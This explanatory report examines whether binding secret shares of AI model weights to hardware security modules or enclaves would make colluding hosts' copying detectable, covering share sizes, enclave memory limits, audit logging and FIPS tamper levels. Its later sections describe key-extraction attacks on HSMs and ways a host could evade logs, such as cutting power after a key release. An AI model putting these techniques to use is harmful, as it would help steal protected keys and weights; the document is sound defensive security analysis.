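# Binding shares of model weights to hardware security modules or enclaves: would copying leave evidence?

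## Why does copying a share leave no evidence, and what could hardware change?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic on running models on machines that belong to someone else.

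Secret sharing is one way to place a model with other organisations without giving it to any of them. The developer splits the weights into several random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends each to a different host, an organisation that stores the share and computes with it on its own machines. Anyone with the full set can reconstruct the weights, but one share alone is useless. Hosts can secretly copy their shares and combine the copies, and the cryptography does not detect this. The developer could respond by confining each share in hardware that its host cannot read directly. A host would then have to defeat the hardware to copy its share, and the attack might leave evidence.

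### Splitting one weight among three hosts

In secret sharing, a dealer divides a secret into shares for *n* shareholders. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) defines a threshold *t* such that any *t* shareholders can recover the secret, while any *t* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. In additive secret sharing, the simplest version, the threshold is *n*, so recovery takes every share.

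A developer can split a weight of 42 among three hosts by doing all sums modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. The developer draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, say 17 and 68, and gives them to hosts A and B. Host C receives the number that brings the total to 42, which is 42 − 17 − 68 = −43, or 57 modulo 100. Adding the three shares gives 17 + 68 + 57 = 142, and the last two digits are 42.

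If only A and B combine their shares, they get 85. The weight is 42 if C holds 57, 43 if C holds 58, and so on, with each of the hundred possible weights matching exactly one value of C's share. The developer was equally likely to draw 17 and 68 whatever the weight was, so seeing those shares doesn't make any weight more likely than it was before. The same is true for B and C, whose total is 25, and for A and C, whose total is 74. More computing power would not help any pair, because its two shares contain no information about the weight.

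For a whole model, the developer repeats this for every weight, with fresh random numbers and a much larger modulus. Weights are fractions, so the developer first scales them up and rounds them to whole numbers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses moduli of 2³¹ − 1 and 2⁶¹ − 1. Its scheme is related to the additive one, but each share is a point on a polynomial, and fewer than all the shares can be enough to recover the weight.

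### Running the model without rebuilding it

Secure multi-party computation lets the hosts run the model jointly while every weight stays split. Storing the weights as shares would be of little use if the hosts had to rebuild them each time a user sent a question. *Federated Inference* (2026) writes this joint computation as ⟦y⟧ = ⟦M⟧(⟦x⟧), where the double brackets mark a value that exists only as shares. The hosts apply a split model M to a split input x and get a split answer y, which the user puts together.

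The hosts can add two weights without communicating. Suppose a second weight, 7, is split into the shares 90, 31 and 86. Each host adds its two shares and keeps the last two digits, which gives 7, 99 and 43. These sum to 149, and the last two digits, 49, equal 42 + 7.

Multiplying two secret numbers takes a round of messages. The standard method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes for language models, uses a Beaver triple: two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, all three already split among the hosts. To multiply a weight *x* by an input *y*, the hosts work out and reveal to one another only the differences ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y* − *b*. The product then follows from the identity

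*xy* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ.

With *x* = 42, *y* = 3, *a* = 10 and *b* = 95, the product *c* is 950, which is 50 modulo 100. The hosts see ε = 32 and δ = 8, which reveal nothing about 42 and 3 because *a* and *b* were random. The right-hand side is 50 + 3,040 + 80 + 256 = 3,426, which is 26 modulo 100, as is 42 × 3 = 126. Each triple is used only once. *FuseFSS* (2026) points out that if two secret values had the same mask, subtracting one revealed number from the other would reveal the difference between the secrets.

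The linear layers of a neural network perform matrix multiplication, which consists entirely of such additions and multiplications. Other steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, need their own protocols.

All of this protects the weights only if the hosts do not pool their shares. The literature states this condition as an assumption about who is corrupt. *FuseFSS* uses what it calls the common setting of "two non-colluding servers", with at most one of them corrupt (it treats the weights as public by default and protects the user's input). Most protocols for three or four parties tolerate one corrupt party, according to Zhang and colleagues. *SecureRouter* goes further and assumes that every participant follows the instructions exactly. None of these protocols contains a mechanism that prevents the hosts from colluding. The assumption is about how organisations behave, so someone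 other than the cryptographer has to ensure that it holds.

### Why pooling is invisible

Weingart observed in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), a survey of attacks on hardware, that a thief can take information without removing it from where its owner keeps it. Suppose host A's share is the number 17, and A sends a copy to host B over a private line. A still has its share, so every later message it sends in the joint computation is the same as if it had never made the copy.

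Stronger protocols do not detect copying. Passive security protects against hosts that follow the rules but try to learn secrets from what they see, and active security also protects against hosts that break the rules. *CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, 2022), a system for analysing personal data, combines active security with a check value on each shared item, so that the computation exposes a host that alters a share or deviates from the protocol. A host that copies its share does neither, so the share still passes the check.

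Dziembowski and colleagues conclude more generally that if *t* shareholders send one another their shares, the scheme is no longer secure, and the dealer cannot tell that this happened unless she can monitor their communication. Proving it to a judge is even harder. In a follow-up, Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) contrast leaking information, which is "often impossible to detect", with active misbehaviour, which other participants can detect and punish.

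The same point appears in *On Verifiable TEE and Slashable Threshold Networks*, a short note about threshold decryption on the document-sharing site HackMD. There the secret is a decryption key, split among the nodes of a network, and any *t* nodes can decrypt together. In the note's example, a sealed auction, bidders encrypt their bids, and the nodes should open only the winning bid, and only after the auction closes. But *t* of them could secretly open bids early. Many such networks require deposits that a node forfeits if the others can show that it cheated. Here they could not show it, because secret decryption "doesn't leave any cryptographically verifiable trace". The note is informal, but Dziembowski and colleagues reach the same result in peer-reviewed work, and the argument also applies when the secret is a set of weights. The note suggests putting the key shares in enclaves that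 sign a numbered record of each use.

Dziembowski and colleagues reject a purely cryptographic fix in which the dealer signs each share so that a signed share in the wrong hands proves a leak, because a host can strip off the signature and send the bare number. Colluders also don't need to exchange shares. They can feed them into their own multi-party computation and extract only what they want to know. With model weights, colluding hosts could query the model themselves, using the same kind of protocol they run for the developer. That would be unauthorised use without any copy, which is a separate problem from pooling.

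Dziembowski and colleagues instead propose a scheme in which illegally reconstructing the secret produces a proof that one colluder can use against another. The scheme requires more hash computations (a hash is a short fingerprint of data) than the colluders could carry out quickly inside a multi-party computation. It is intended for secrets that eventually become public, such as auction bids or documents under embargo. It suits weights poorly, because they should never become public and the hosts have to compute on them jointly every day. It also offers no protection against a single entity that controls enough of the hosts, because that entity has no accomplice who could use the proof against it.

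Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises on the internet for shares of someone else's secret, pays each server a large reward and promises it immunity. If the secret is a valuable model, the hosts could be tempted to pool their shares even without an outside buyer, because they could use the model themselves.

### What hardware adds

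The military faced a similar problem with cryptographic keys. For many years the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians. Engineers then set out "to reduce the street value of key material to zero", according to the security-engineering chapter *Tamper Resistance*. They could build devices that made the key hard to extract or devices that made extraction obvious. The proposal for weights draws on both approaches.

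Hardware security modules (HSMs) are older than enclaves. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines one as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and provides cryptographic processing. Software outside the module sends it data and receives results, while the key stays inside. The design goes back to the 1970s, when banks wanted to keep customers' PINs from their own staff. Early modules were small computers in metal cases. Opening the lid triggered switches that cut power to the key memory, which destroyed the keys.

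An HSM protects small secrets, and key wrapping lets it protect large files too. In NIST's strict sense, key wrapping means encrypting one key under another, but the term is also convenient for encrypting a large file under a small key. The encrypted file can then sit on any disk, and the hardware needs to protect only the key.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor, or a whole protected virtual machine, with encrypted memory. It can compute on the secret as well as store it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the hardware shuts out even the operating system and disables debugging tools inside the enclave. The design therefore denies access even to the person who owns and runs the machine. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version.

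A developer in another city can use attestation to check that a host is running a real enclave with the agreed software. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs a statement of the hash with a secret attestation key inside the chip. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the current international standard for cryptographic modules, describes the resulting record as one of measurements, which can cover software, firmware, hardware and configuration settings. A key service can then release the key to an encrypted share only when the request carries a valid attestation of the approved code. The attestation key must stay secret because anyone who obtained it could sign a false statement.

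How a device behaves when someone attacks it is a further matter, and Weingart's survey separates properties that people often run together:

- A *tamper-resistant* device is like a bank vault. It makes the attack slow and hard, but a neat thief who replaces what he cut away may leave an owner who never learns of the loss.
- A *tamper-responding* device is like a burglar alarm. It detects the intrusion and acts on it, for instance by erasing its secrets.
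- A *tamper-evident* device keeps a mark of the intrusion, such as white paint that bleeds red when someone scratches it. It neither stops the attack nor reacts to it.

Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, defines tamper evidence as an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. Smith adds that security seals, its most basic form, are often easy to defeat. The audit is essential because, as Weingart points out, no one will find the evidence if no one looks for it.

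These devices were first designed to protect their owners from attacks by others. A bank bought an HSM to protect its own keys, and its own guards watched the visiting engineer. *Tamper Resistance* names that maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent for early modules, because he could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A host that means to pool its share is in a stronger position than the engineer, because it controls the machine, the building, the guards and most of the logs, and can take as long as it likes.

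### The proposal as three claims

Published designs already combine shares with enclaves. CoVault places each party's share in an enclave from a different manufacturer, so that an attacker has to defeat several unrelated products. Its purpose is to make a breach harder, and De Viti and colleagues do not rely on anyone noticing one. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), which models the protection of a valuable invention or other secret, comes closer to the idea at issue. In an appendix it gives each of several enclave providers a share that is worthless unless at least *k* of them collude, and then assigns colluders a probability of detection and a penalty. The model takes that probability as given. Whether real hardware supplies one depends on three claims:

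1. **The host cannot read its share by ordinary means.** No administrator's password, backup, debugging tool or software update gives the host the share in readable form. If one does, copying is as silent as it was without the hardware.

2. **A copy therefore needs an extraction event.** The host has to do something to the hardware that normal operation never involves, such as opening a case, attaching a probe or exploiting a flaw in the code. The claim fails if the share also exists in readable form outside the device, or if the developer can mistake an imitation for a real enclave and send the share there. Researchers have published attacks on enclaves and on their attestation, so extraction is possible in practice.

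3. **The event leaves a trace that someone other than the host will see.** A broken seal in a locked room that only the host enters does not count, nor does a log that the host can edit or an erased key that the host can explain as a power failure. The trace has to reach the developer, another host or an inspector, and it has to look different from an ordinary fault.

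## How large is a share, and what hardware can hold it?

Hardware can keep a host from reading its share only if the whole share fits inside the protected area. The space a share needs depends on how many weights the model has and whether the host computes with the share or only stores it.

### From weights to shares

Developers usually store a weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A model with 7 billion weights occupies 14 GB, and a model with a trillion occupies 2 TB. If a host only stores its share, the share is exactly as large as the full set of weights, because each 16-bit weight splits into 16-bit shares. If the developer first rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, the share shrinks in proportion.

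Computing on shares requires wider numbers. If the developer multiplies fractions by 2¹⁶ to make them whole numbers, the product of a weight and an input carries that factor twice, which uses 32 bits for the fraction alone. Adding up 4,096 such products, a common row length in a 7-billion-weight model, can take another 12 bits. If the total exceeds the modulus, it wraps round and the answer is wrong. Many protocols therefore compute modulo 2⁶⁴ (a 64-bit ring). *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) does so for a model used in drug discovery. Each share of a weight then takes 8 bytes, however few bits the weight had, so one share of the whole model takes 56 GB for 7 billion weights and 8 TB for a trillion.

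Zhang and colleagues use a smaller modulus, 2³¹ − 1, which fits in 4 bytes and would halve both figures. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) trains a small language model with 1-bit weights and 4-bit intermediate values. Smaller numbers allow a smaller modulus, but the developer has to retrain the model and may lose accuracy.

Other protocols need more storage per host. In replicated secret sharing, which *MPCache* (2025) describes for language models, the developer makes three pieces and gives each of three hosts two of them. The weight 42 again becomes 17, 68 and 57, but host A holds 17 and 68, host B holds 68 and 57, and host C holds 57 and 17. The extra piece lets each host do its part of a multiplication alone, without a Beaver triple. To multiply 42 by 3, with the 3 split into 50, 20 and 33, host A computes 17 × 50 + 68 × 50 + 17 × 20 = 4,590 and keeps the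 last two digits, 90. Hosts B and C get 44 and 92 in the same way. The three results sum to 226, which gives 26, the correct answer modulo 100. Each host then masks its result and sends it to a neighbour, so every host holds two pieces of the product.

Replication doubles the memory that each host needs. It also makes pooling easier, because any two of the three hosts together hold all the pieces.

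| What the host holds | 7 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share for storage only, 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 2 TB |
| Share for computing, 64-bit ring | 56 GB | 8 TB |
| Two of three pieces, 64-bit ring | 112 GB | 16 TB |

These are minimum sizes, because the host also needs room for its shares of the user's input and of every intermediate result, and for random material that the hosts use once and discard. In the drug-discovery system, one prediction involves 12,624 comparisons between secret numbers, and the keys for those comparisons alone take up more than 10 MB per prediction on each server.

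### Security modules and processor enclaves

An HSM is far too small to hold these shares. Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, a 2026 product brief for a rack-mounted module that serves keys to other machines, lists versions with 4 MB to 64 MB of memory. The largest could hold well over a million 32-byte encryption keys, but it would take 875 of these modules to hold a 56 GB share and 125,000 to hold 8 TB. Thales lets customers run their own code inside the module, so computing on a share there is possible in principle, but 64 MB has room for only 8 million 64-bit numbers, roughly a thousandth of the smaller model.

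The first enclaves were hardly larger. Intel's SGX, which appeared in 2015, protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. In its original version, all the enclaves on a machine together had at most 256 MB of protected memory, according to Wilke's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*. A 56 GB share is about 220 times that size.

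Intel redesigned SGX for its server processors in 2021. According to a support article that Intel last reviewed in June 2026, enclaves can use up to 512 GB of memory per processor, or 1 TB in a two-processor machine. The limit varies by model and is only 128 GB or 64 GB on some recent ones. A 56 GB share would therefore fit on almost any of these processors, though with little room to spare on those limited to 64 GB. An 8 TB share would need eight two-processor machines with the full 512 GB per processor, and replicated sharing would need about sixteen such machines.

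Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, have no such fixed limit. Wilke explains that the practical limit is the machine's installed memory. An ordinary server can hold either version of the 7-billion-weight share.

### What the larger enclaves gave up

The first SGX had a small protected memory with strong guarantees. Whenever the processor wrote a block of data to this memory, it encrypted the block with a fresh counter value and computed a message authentication code, a check value that nobody can produce without a secret key. This protected the block's integrity, because the code no longer matched if the host altered the block.

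A code alone does not ensure freshness, because the host could restore an old block along with its old code and counter. The processor therefore built a Merkle tree: it hashed the codes and counters in groups, then hashed those hashes, and so on until it had a single value, which it kept on the chip. If the host restored an old block, the hashes no longer produced the value on the chip, and the processor detected the mismatch.

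This protection slowed memory access and took up space. The processor had to check a path through the tree at every read and update it at every write, and the path grew longer as the memory grew. Wilke puts the memory overhead of the tree and codes at roughly 25%. *SecScale* (2024), a research proposal for large enclaves, likewise attributes the 128 to 256 MB limit to the loss of performance.

Server SGX has no integrity tree. The ciphertext of each 16-byte block depends only on the key, the block's address and its contents, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If someone with access to the memory chips puts back an old block, the processor decrypts it as if it were current. Intel confirms that removing the tree made terabyte-sized enclaves possible, yet still calls the new memory "integrity-protected", while Wilke finds no cryptographic integrity or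 freshness in it. Both descriptions may be accurate in their own terms. Server SGX tracks which memory belongs to an enclave and blocks software outside the enclave from accessing that memory, but it doesn't detect changes made directly to the memory chips.

The two virtual-machine designs, SEV-SNP and TDX, made a similar trade-off. SEV-SNP stops the host's software from writing to protected memory but has no check value on the data. TDX offers an optional 28-bit check value. A random forgery would pass about once in 268 million attempts, and a failed check permanently disables that piece of memory. But the check value is stored in the same memory chips as the data, and TDX does not guarantee freshness either.

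The loss matters less for the share itself than for data that changes while the model is running, such as the program's own state and the tables that control who may read what. Weights do not change during that time, so an old copy of a weight is the same as the current one. Attackers with brief access to the memory modules have exploited the gap, and Wilke describes an attack on SEV-SNP that ends in forged attestations.

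*SecScale* divides memory into two regions to try to recover some of what was lost. A Merkle tree covers one region, of 128 MB, and a large set of much shorter trees of authentication codes covers the other, of 512 GB. A 56 GB share would take up about a ninth of the larger region. However, Wilke notes that industry has not adopted earlier academic improvements to the Merkle tree.

### Accelerators and the links between them

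Large models run on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once, and most accelerators are NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing, which extends an enclave from the main processor onto the accelerator. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory as 80 GB, so one H100 can hold a 56 GB share with 24 GB left for everything else. A replicated share needs two H100s.

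Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 183 GB of usable memory on the newer B200 (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), so a single chip can hold the replicated share. Each B300 has 288 GB, with eight chips to a server, according to *Secure AI*, a page by the server manufacturer Supermicro.

For the trillion-weight model, a single host would need this many devices just to hold its 8 TB share:

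| Hardware | Protected memory | Devices for 56 GB | Devices for 8 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Luna network HSM | 64 MB | 875 | 125,000 |
| First SGX | 256 MB | 219 | 31,250 |
| Server SGX, largest models | 512 GB | 1 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 100 |
| B200 | 183 GB | 1 | 44 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 1 | 28 |

Replicated sharing doubles the device counts in the last column, to within one device. With eight accelerators per server, 44 B200s require six servers and 28 B300s require four. Every other host needs a similar cluster.

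Once a share spans several chips, the hardware must also protect the links between them, which are a weak point on the H100. According to ACM Queue, a firewall in the chip's ordinary confidential mode stops neighbouring GPUs from reading protected memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Another mode places eight H100s or H200s and their four switches in one protected virtual machine, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Anyone who could tap those links could read the traffic.

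The ETH Zurich study *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. That memory shares a package with the processor, so an attacker cannot unplug it like a memory module. Chrapek and colleagues state that the next generation encrypts both the memory and NVLink, but they could not rent a next-generation GPU in confidential mode to test this. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted NVLink on four B200s and found that encryption reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18%.

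Encrypted NVLink protects data moving between the chips inside one of these servers. Between servers, data normally travels straight from one GPU's memory to the network card, but confidential mode blocks that route. The data must instead pass through the main processor on each side, and the host must encrypt network traffic separately. Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 3 GB/s for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s for ordinary ones. A trillion-weight share spread over six servers would meet this bottleneck whenever the servers exchanged intermediate results.

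Newer equipment may remove this limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and all their connections form a single protected domain. An 8 TB share would need about 111 GB on each GPU, which is less memory than a B200 already has. This is the manufacturer's own product page, though, and isn't evidence of how well the protection withstands attack.

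### What enclaves and shares cost in speed

Researchers have measured how much enclaves slow models mostly with unsplit weights. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B, an open model of the size considered here, on one server processor. SGX slowed it by about 5% to 6%, and TDX by 5.5% to 11%. With two processors in one machine, the slowdown rose to 12% to 24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. Part of the slowdown came from encrypting the connection between the processors, and the rest from software that placed data in the wrong processor's memory. A share too large for one processor's memory could therefore slow down much more than the model did on a single processor.

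Results on GPUs vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues found that Llama2 7B lost 4% to 8% of its throughput (text produced per second) on an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured the delay of individual requests, which grew by about 21% for Mistral-7B and by 27% to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. But Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% added delay for Qwen-32B, a model of similar size, on the same kind of chip with inputs of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

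Asad and Grunseid explain much of this spread. In confidential mode, arithmetic inside the GPU takes almost no extra time, but each command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of their tests, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds per step. This delay is a smaller fraction of the total when steps are longer, as they are with long inputs or many simultaneous users. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200.

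Software matters as much as the chip. With standard software, Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of 34% to 39% for Qwen3-8B on one B200, because the GPU sat idle while each new token travelled back to the main processor. After they changed the software, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 lost under 1% in most settings. MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection works.

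Inference on shares is much slower, with or without an enclave. Chrapek and colleagues consider it impractical for language models, so they turned to enclaves. According to *Cascade* (2025), the multiplications are fairly efficient, but the steps between them, such as replacing negative values with zero, slow the process down.

GPUs also help less than one would expect because, as *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* explains, they have no fast way to multiply matrices of 64-bit integers. The usual substitute, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, is exact only up to 2⁵³, and shares are random over the full 64-bit range, so almost all of them are larger than that. A programmer can split each number into four 16-bit pieces and multiply those, but each multiplication then becomes ten, even after leaving out the products that are zero modulo 2⁶⁴.

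Published speed-ups mostly compare one such system with another. *FuseFSS*, running BERT-large on 128-token inputs with two servers and one Blackwell GPU each, was 25.7% faster than an earlier system called Sigma. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, a twentieth of the 7 billion in the smaller model considered here, so the result is weak evidence about that model and even weaker evidence about one with a trillion weights.

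Adding enclaves to a computation on shares seems to add comparatively little overhead. *SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on shares inside enclaves. All the enclaves must pass attestation together before any machine may store or process a share. The store that holds the shares numbers each version so that nobody can restore an old one undetected. This provides in software some of the freshness protection that the hardware lacks. Running in real enclaves slowed the system by 8.3%. That figure is for training, and inference may differ, but it is the most direct measurement of the combination proposed for weights.

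In *Loricae*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also run multi-party computation inside enclaves. On a local network, they report speeds 1.2 to 71.4 times those of earlier protocols that resist active cheating. They assume that an enclave may leak any data it holds except its cryptographic keys, because they doubt that anyone can eliminate every leak, and they use secret sharing to make such leaks harmless. This reasoning counts against the proposal, because the leaks are not harmless if the hosts are willing to collude. Each host could collect the share from its own enclave and pool it with the others.

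### The whole share, or only its key

A host that only stores its share can rely on an HSM and key wrapping, because the module protects a 32-byte key whether the encrypted share is 14 GB or 2 TB.

Computing with the share changes this, because the processor needs the share itself. If the HSM hands over the key or decrypts the file, and the computation then runs in ordinary memory, the host can copy the decrypted share from there. The module would have handled only a permitted request, and anything it logged would be the same whether or not the host made a copy.

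In an additive scheme, all but one of the shares are purely random, so the developer could generate each of those from a 32-byte seed and keep the seed in an HSM. This does not avoid the problem, because the host would still have to expand the seed to 56 GB before it could compute.

A host that runs the model therefore needs the whole share inside an enclave. For 7 billion weights, one server processor or one accelerator is enough today. For a trillion weights, enough memory exists, but each host would need either dozens of accelerators with slow connections between servers or one of the new protected racks. At that scale, the speed of inference on shares is a bigger obstacle than memory.

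An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so the share has to stay encrypted on disk between runs. An HSM can still hold the decryption key and release it only to an enclave that passes attestation.

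## What does a hardware security module record if it holds only the key?

Suppose a host keeps its 56 GB share encrypted on an ordinary disk, and an HSM in the same room holds the key. For now, the host's server has no enclave. The host restarts the server twice a year, and each time the server needs the HSM's help to decrypt the share. The HSM can log these requests. Whether the log would also reveal a copy depends on what happens to the share between the disk and the running model.

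### The path of one share

The developer draws a random 32-byte file key and encrypts the share with it. The host's HSM holds a second key, the wrapping key, which never leaves the module. The developer encrypts the file key so that only the wrapping key can decrypt it, then sends the host both the encrypted share and the encrypted file key.

| Step | What the HSM can log | What it cannot detect |
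|---|---|---|
| The host stores the encrypted share and the wrapped file key on disk | The creation of the wrapping key | Copies of the encrypted files, which are harmless without the key |
| The server logs in to the HSM and sends it the wrapped file key | The login, with time, user and result | The purpose of the request |
| The HSM decrypts the file key and returns it to the server | The operation, with time, user and result | What the server does with the 32 bytes |
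| The server decrypts the share into its working memory | Nothing | That 56 GB of readable numbers now exist |
| The server runs the model | Nothing | Any copy of the share or of the file key |

According to Thales' *Audit Logging*, the manual for one of its Luna modules, each log entry records when an event occurred, who initiated it, what it was and whether it succeeded. Entrust's *Audit Logging* lists everything its nShield modules can log, and every item is a command to the module. Once the server has the file key, it does not need to send further commands, so the module has nothing more to log.

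The log therefore records releases of the key, not copies of the share. With two restarts a year, it records two releases a year, however many copies the host makes. Instead of copying 56 GB, the host can save the 32-byte file key, keep the encrypted file, and decrypt it years later on another machine without contacting the HSM again.

A developer could instead have the HSM keep the file key and decrypt the share. If the server sent the file in 16 MB pieces, this would take 3,500 requests at every restart. The log would be much longer, but the decrypted share would still be in the server's memory.

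The count of key releases is somewhat useful, because a third release in a year with only two restarts would need an explanation. Thales' cloud service also logs the network address behind each request (*Service Audit Logs*), so a request from an unfamiliar machine would stand out. But a host that plans to pool its share with others can copy it during a scheduled restart, from the usual machine.

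### Who turns the log on, and who keeps it

Many modules don't record the release itself unless someone changes the settings. On the Luna module, logging is controlled by a separate auditor role, which is disabled by default. Until someone sets up that role, the module logs only critical events such as tampering and the erasure of its contents, according to Thales. The auditor can then choose to log every use of a key or only the first. Thales suggests logging only the first use for keys that are used very often, because each record takes up some of the module's capacity. With that setting, the log could miss every restart after the first.

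The nShield modules do not log decryption either, unless the key has a logging flag set. The customer also has to enable logging when first setting up the modules and cannot add it later. A developer would have to agree on both settings with the host before sending the share.

The Luna module's log ends up on the host's own disk, where the host could edit it. To expose editing, the module computes a check value for each record from a secret inside the module, the text of the record, and the previous record's check value. If the host rewrites or deletes the record of one release, the check values no longer match from that point on. The module also keeps the latest check value in its own memory, which exposes deletion of the newest records. The developer can import the logging secret, in encrypted form, into a compatible HSM of its own and verify the records there. The host cannot get an unlogged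 release by filling the log, because a module with no room for more records stops nearly all operations.

Entrust warns that an nShield module may still lose log records when it shuts down abnormally. This leaves a gap in the numbering, but the size of the gap is only an upper limit on the number of records lost, which may be zero. A host might erase the record of a release by cutting the power just afterward, and the developer would find the same gap as after an accidental power failure. If the host updates the firmware without first closing the log, the log has no final record, and nobody can prove that it is complete.

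A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the wrapping key elsewhere. When one customer of the cloud provider AWS uses another customer's key in AWS's key service, AWS logs the operation in both accounts. A developer that owned the key would have a record of each release that the host could not delete. The developer would not learn of requests that AWS refused for lack of permission, because those appear only in the caller's account. For security reasons, AWS also leaves the decrypted data out of the log. This keeps the file key from being stolen from the log, but the entries have the same limit as those of a module in the host's own building.

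The log is much better evidence if the host only stores its share, for example as a backup. No key releases are then expected, so a single entry shows that someone has obtained the key. The settings still have to be right and the developer has to read the log, but nobody has to distinguish suspicious use from normal use.

### What happens when someone opens the module

A host could try to avoid the log by taking the wrapping key out of the HSM physically. The strongest modules are built to make this fail. The US government's standard for them is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It covers software and user roles as well as physical security, for which it has four levels. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) and the chipmaker's guide AMD's *Physical Security* summarise them as follows:

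| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover, and visible evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, individually numbered seals, and sensors on covers and doors that trigger immediate erasure of unprotected secrets |
| 4 | Sensors around the entire enclosure, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against deliberately induced faults |

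At Level 3, the sensors may cover only the lid, so a hole drilled through the side might miss them, although the module must also have a strong case or coating. At Level 4, the sensors cover every side. Level 4 enclosures typically contain a fine mesh of conductors, so a drill or probe breaks a circuit as it enters.

According to IBM's security policy for its 4770 card (2023), if something penetrates the mesh, the card erases its secrets in less than a millisecond and never works again. It does the same if its temperature falls below about −38 °C or rises above about 90 °C. The lower limit matters because extreme cold can preserve the contents of memory chips after the power goes off. Smaller deviations only hold the card in a reset state until conditions return to normal, and its secrets survive. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the card at Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2.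 The certificate's end date was 21 September 2026, which affects its official status but not the card's tamper response.

This is the kind of evidence the proposal needs, since a host that opened the card would lose the key and be left with a card that no longer works. But erasure can also have an innocent cause, since a battery that runs too low triggers it and careless shipping can too. IBM advises administrators to check which type of tamper event the card reports and compare it with other logs. In the proposal, the host would normally be the administrator, so the developer would need to get the report, or the card itself, from the party under suspicion.

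The larger difficulty is that the mesh surrounds the key but not the share. According to IBM, the 4770 never releases its secret keys in unprotected form, so the wrapping key can always stay inside the mesh. The share is too large to be kept there. While the model runs, the readable share is in the server's memory modules, outside the range of the card's sensors, so someone who controls the host has no need to touch the card to get the share.

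### Secrets taken through the software interface

Attackers have also taken keys from HSMs without opening the devices. Many modules accept commands through PKCS #11, a standard interface that lets an owner mark a key as one the module must not reveal. *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (Bédrune and Campana, 2019) describes a classic way around this protection. The attacker uses the module to wrap, or encrypt, the protected key under a second key, which the module may permit because the output is encrypted. The attacker then uses the module to decrypt that output with the second key, and it returns the protected key in readable form. If the log covered both operations, it would contain one successful wrap and one successful decryption, and an auditor would have to know that the combination is dangerous.

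In 2015 the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini published an attack on Luna modules. One command made new keys from parts of an existing key, so a logged-in user could split a 256-bit key into 16 pieces of 16 bits each. The user had the module compute a check value with each piece, then tried all 65,536 possible values of the piece until one gave the same result. Recovering the whole key this way takes at most about a million attempts, compared with up to 2²⁵⁶ for guessing all 256 bits at once. The maker, SafeNet, disabled the weak commands in its default configuration. A researcher had presented the same attack at a conference twelve years earlier.

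Bédrune and Campana, from the security team (Ledger Donjon) of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, targeted a plug-in card certified at FIPS 140-2 Level 3. Epoxy resin covered its components, and opening or moving the card made all its secrets inaccessible. They assumed an attacker who could run programs on the server holding the card but had no password for the card and no physical access to it.

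The researchers sent the card randomly altered commands and watched for crashes, which exposed 14 flaws. One was in a feature for pausing a hash computation, which let the card export the unfinished state and load it again later. If the researchers changed the byte that identified the type of hash, the card treated the data as the wrong kind of object. This let them overwrite part of its memory and run their own code. They changed the password check to accept any password, logged in as administrator, and installed a program that copied the card's entire encrypted storage and the key to decrypt it, which gave them every secret on the card.

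Another flaw let an administrator install firmware signed with the administrator's own key instead of the maker's. According to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), the team also installed a backdoor that survived a full update and could make the card's future keys predictable.

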